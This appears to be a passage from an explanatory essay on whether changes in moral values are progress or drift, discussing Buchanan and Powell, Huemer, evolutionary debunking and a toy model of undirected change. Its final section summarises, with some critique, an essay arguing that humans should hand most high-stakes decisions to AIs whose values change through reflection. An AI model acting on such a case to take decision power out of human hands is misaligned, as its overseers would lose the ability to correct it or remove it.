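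An exclusive morality, with its distrust of outsiders, may be a similar defence. It protected early humans from raids, disease and competition for resources, but deprived them of trade, marriage partners and allies. People who were wary in dangerous surroundings and more open in safe ones would have done better than people who were always wary. Buchanan and Powell compare this capacity to a dial rather than a switch, since a morality can be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others.

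Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped harsh conditions such as physical insecurity, disease and fierce competition between groups. They add that it can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. People may believe this falsely, especially when someone powerful benefits from spreading the belief. The recent rise in measured bias among Americans would fit this account if a sense of threat caused it.

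Huemer considers a similar idea, that people inherit a tendency to become liberal when they are well off and secure. He rejects it because he sees no reason why such a tendency would have helped anyone reproduce, and because the aristocrats of the past were secure but not liberal. Buchanan and Powell's account supplies the missing reason, that hostility to outsiders has disadvantages. The aristocrats may not be a strong counterexample either, since many of them had to worry about rivals, invasions and revolts.

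The evolutionary story itself is harder to confirm. Buchanan and Powell infer what early humans were like partly from chimpanzees, whose groups fight over scarce food, and bonobos, which have plenty of food and live more peacefully. Both species are equally close to us, but they argue that our common ancestor was more like a chimpanzee, because bonobos have features such as small teeth and short faces that usually appear when animals evolve to be less aggressive. They think their main conclusion holds even if this story is wrong, because it requires only that people can respond flexibly to outsiders, not that natural selection favored this ability.

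Buchanan and Powell count greater inclusion as progress, but growing up in safety is not a reason to believe that outsiders matter. If a man welcomes foreigners only because he had a peaceful childhood, his attitude is moral drift, even if it is also progress. Safety may also make people calm enough to follow an argument they would otherwise have ignored. In that case they change their attitudes because they have better reasons, though safety explains the timing.

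Safety alone may not make people care much more about outsiders. Buchanan and Powell warn that people can cooperate with outsiders purely out of self-interest. They also think that favouritism towards one's own group is older than hostility to other groups and varies less with circumstances. This could help explain why people in many countries still favour those close to them when dividing money between two people who pose no threat.

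Buchanan and Powell conclude that the trend towards inclusion is not inevitable and perhaps not even probable. *Butchering Benevolence* objects that they concede too much to evolutionary conservatives, who think that our inherited psychology severely limits how inclusive we can become.

### Does evolution discredit both old and new values?

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses this example, inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, to introduce evolutionary debunking arguments, in which natural selection takes the place of the pill.

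Sharon Street gave a well-known version of the evolutionary debunking argument in 2006. She argues that natural selection has strongly shaped people's values, and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, our values are therefore very unlikely to match them. The argument would discredit the agent's concern for Cy as much as her loyalty to Ana.

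Huemer replies that natural selection cannot explain liberal values. If these values had always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they never helped, natural selection explains the illiberal values of the past, so it discredits only those. If they began to help only recently, they have still spread far too quickly for natural selection to be the cause, since nobody thinks racists started having fewer children than other people in the 1960s.

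Some philosophers use debunking arguments against particular values. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, and François Jaquet, who argues that it undermines people's tendency to favour their own species. The same kind of argument could readily be made against the belief that one's own people matter more. If it succeeds, an agent who stops favouring Ana for her ethnicity has corrected an error.

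Buchanan and Powell's account makes it harder to use evolution to discredit only inclusive attitudes or only exclusive ones, because natural selection may also have given people a tendency to be open in safe surroundings. But natural selection best explains inclusive attitudes where outsiders have something to offer. *Butchering Benevolence* notes that standard evolutionary explanations seem unable to account for concern for people who aren't useful partners. The agent's concern for Cy, who may never be able to repay her, is therefore harder to debunk than a trader's openness to foreign merchants.

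Street accepts that there are moral facts, but she defends constructivism, which holds that these facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's own moral attitudes. Different attitudes would have produced different moral facts, much as different customs would have produced different rules of etiquette. On this view, people can still be wrong about what their own attitudes imply, so their moral beliefs can improve.

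### Can values improve if there is no moral truth?

In the comments on Barnett's post about the long-term effects of a cure for ageing, MichaelStJules objected that much moral progress happens because people with wrong views die, so longer lives would slow it down. Barnett replied that what people call moral progress could equally be moral drift. He thinks of morals as preferences, and if each generation simply has slightly different preferences from the last, it makes little sense to him to call some of them fundamentally better.

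MichaelStJules is an antirealist too, but he thinks people can still regard their views as improved. By his standard, a view is better if someone would endorse it with less bias, more information and more reflection, and later generations may come closer to meeting that standard than he does. He admits that biased handling of new information could have made his own views worse. He also accepts that people who reflect well might still disagree, because there is no objective way to decide how much weight each reason deserves.

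This is a good reply to the claim that antirealists can't believe in moral progress. If someone stops believing that foreigners feel less pain than her own people, and cares more about foreigners as a result, her values are better informed whether or not there are moral truths. Barnett accepted that some antirealists can consistently believe in progress. The remaining dispute was over whether values actually change through reflection.

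Barnett doubted that letting everyone alive die and putting their descendants in charge was a reliable way to improve values, because there are many more ways for values to get worse than to get better. MichaelStJules answered that each change for the worse is less likely if reason has some influence, and that young people can examine their elders' views with less attachment to them. Barnett cited the rise of Donald Trump's populism as an example of a change that seems to have had little to do with reflection. He also cited psychologists who think ageing itself makes people more prejudiced, in which case a cure for ageing might reduce prejudice.

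In a comment the following year, Stefan Schubert quoted research on changes in public opinion on eight questions. On six of them, generational turnover explained more of the change than people changing their minds did. This supports MichaelStJules's claim about how opinions change, but it does not show that they improve, since young people can pick up a new view from their classmates as well as from a good argument.

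### Why the past may seem to approach us

Barnett also warns against what he calls the "relative values fallacy". People see that each generation has been more like them than the one before, and infer that future generations will be even more like them. The illustration below uses invented numbers to show how past values can seem to approach present ones even if nothing guides the change.

Suppose a society takes a yes-or-no position on each of ten moral questions, such as whether people should help their kin before needier strangers. In every generation each position has a probability of 0.1 of flipping, whichever way it currently points. If a position matches today's with probability *p* at one distance from the present, it matches with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) one generation further away. Starting from complete agreement today, the expected number of matching positions *k* generations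 away is:

5 × (1 + 0.8^*k*)

| Generations from today | Expected agreement in the past | Expected agreement in the future |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

A historian in any generation would see agreement with her own views rise from about 5.5 to 10 over the ten generations leading up to hers, and her descendants would depart from her views at the same rate. A historian alive today might mistake this rise for humanity working its way towards the truth.

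The illustration can't reproduce everything Huemer describes. Expected agreement never falls below five of the ten questions, because even a society with random views would match ours on half of them on average. Such a society would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of disagreeing with us on all ten, yet people in the distant past seem to have disagreed with modern liberals about nearly everything on Huemer's list. However, he did not choose his issues at random, and anyone who lists only positions that have changed will find that people once disagreed with us about all of them.

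Reversals provide a better check. In the illustration, about two of the ten positions would have changed and then changed back within ten generations. Some real changes have also reversed, including those concerning judicial torture and the moral status of infants and fetuses, though the abolition of slavery has not so far.

Undirected change would also make separate societies less alike. If two societies started with the same ten positions and changed independently, they would agree on about 6.3 of them after three generations and 5.1 after ten. So if societies have converged, either something has pushed them in the same direction or they have copied one another.

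### How could we tell the explanations apart?

The explanations based on moral insight, safe conditions, undirected change and weakened selection differ in what they predict will happen next. The table lists their predictions, though the people who proposed the explanations did not state all of these predictions explicitly.

| What to look for | Moral insight (Huemer) | Safe conditions (Buchanan and Powell) | Undirected change | Weakened selection (Hanson) |
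|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in independent societies | The same | The same if they are equally safe | No common direction | Partly the same in rich, peaceful societies |
| Concern for outsiders when it no longer serves people's interests | Mostly survives | Shrinks if people feel threatened | Survives or disappears by chance | Can survive until war, poverty or low fertility catches up with the group |
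| Response to good arguments | People change their minds | People change their minds if they feel safe | Little response | Little response |
| Consistency across similar cases | Grows over time | Depends on who seems threatening | No pattern | Follows old inclinations more than principles |

Independent societies are hard to find. In the past two centuries almost every country has traded with others, signed treaties or lived under an empire, so convergence in that period is weak evidence of moral insight. Researchers could instead check whether countries that adopted a norm under foreign pressure kept it after the pressure ended. If they did, they probably weren't only obeying, though they may have kept the norm out of habit.

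Changes that go against people's interests are more informative than changes that serve them. Huemer argues that Britain had the power to keep its empire and gave it up because it had developed a conscience. But Britain was deep in debt after the Second World War, so giving up colonies may also have been in its interest. Huemer himself says that Abraham Lincoln freed slaves to help win the American Civil War. A better test would be whether people who came to care about foreigners in good times still help them during a recession or a war. Continued help would count against the view that their concern depended on safety, but Hanson could reply that norms often outlive their usefulness.

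The evidence on whether arguments change people's values is mixed. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson claims that they seldom do and that people mostly go along with the world around them. Mowshowitz replies that this isn't true of him. Hanson's claim fits the finding that few adults lastingly changed their answers over four years, and the experiment in which merely naming an enemy changed people's opinions. But Huemer's account requires only a few reformers to follow arguments, as long as everyone else copies them.

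He compares this with knowing the age of the Earth. Most people who know that it is about 4.5 billion years old couldn't explain how anyone worked that out, but they rely on scientists who used a reliable method. Similarly, if a student rejects slavery because everyone around her does, there may be good reasons that explain her view, even if she couldn't give them. But scientists can check a method for dating rocks against other methods, while people who disagree about morality often disagree about what would count as a check.

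Consistency is easier to observe. If people come to care about animals because animals suffer, they should care as much about a pig as about a dog in equal pain, and about wild animals as well as farmed ones. Barnett claims that most vegans aren't concerned about the suffering of wild animals, and thinks they object mainly to exploitation. If he is right, they may seem inconsistent about suffering but be consistent in opposing exploitation. Consistency also doesn't make a principle correct, since nationalists can apply their principles consistently too.

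### Loyalty to humanity and the values of AI

Some of these writers have applied the question to AI. If human values change greatly anyway, loyalty to the people now alive can conflict with loyalty to the human species. Someone loyal to living people would want to protect their lives and wishes, and might feel closer to an AI that shared their values than to distant human descendants who rejected those values. Someone loyal to the species would prefer the descendants because they are human. Like the choice between Ana and Bo, this is a choice between shared ancestry and shared convictions.

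In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson regards preferring humans over AIs as a form of partiality, and expects AIs to inherit many human values and disputes, much as children do. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, objects that a future without conscious experience would lack what she cares about. Human descendants would probably feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which gives people some reason to expect them to share their values.

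*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs should be willing to change their values through reflection, because locking in twenty-first-century moral beliefs could make their errors permanent. They should also have fairly stable desires that change only for good reasons, which would rule out moral drift as defined here. If there are no moral truths, the essay recommends a compromise between the theories that people would accept after ideal reflection.

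In response to the objection that humans would lose control, Bentham's Bulldog compares the arrangement to representative democracy, in which voters also hand over power. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election. Another worry is that the AIs might arrive at values most people find alien. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans could keep control of nearby resources while AIs used distant parts of space to create as much value as possible.

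That would limit the damage from a mistake, but people would still need to know whether an AI had reasoned well or merely drifted. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and predicts that suitable AIs will hold some moral views that people do not. Agreement among several AIs on an unfamiliar view would be better evidence if they had learned from different sources, since AIs trained on the same human writing could agree just because of that shared training.
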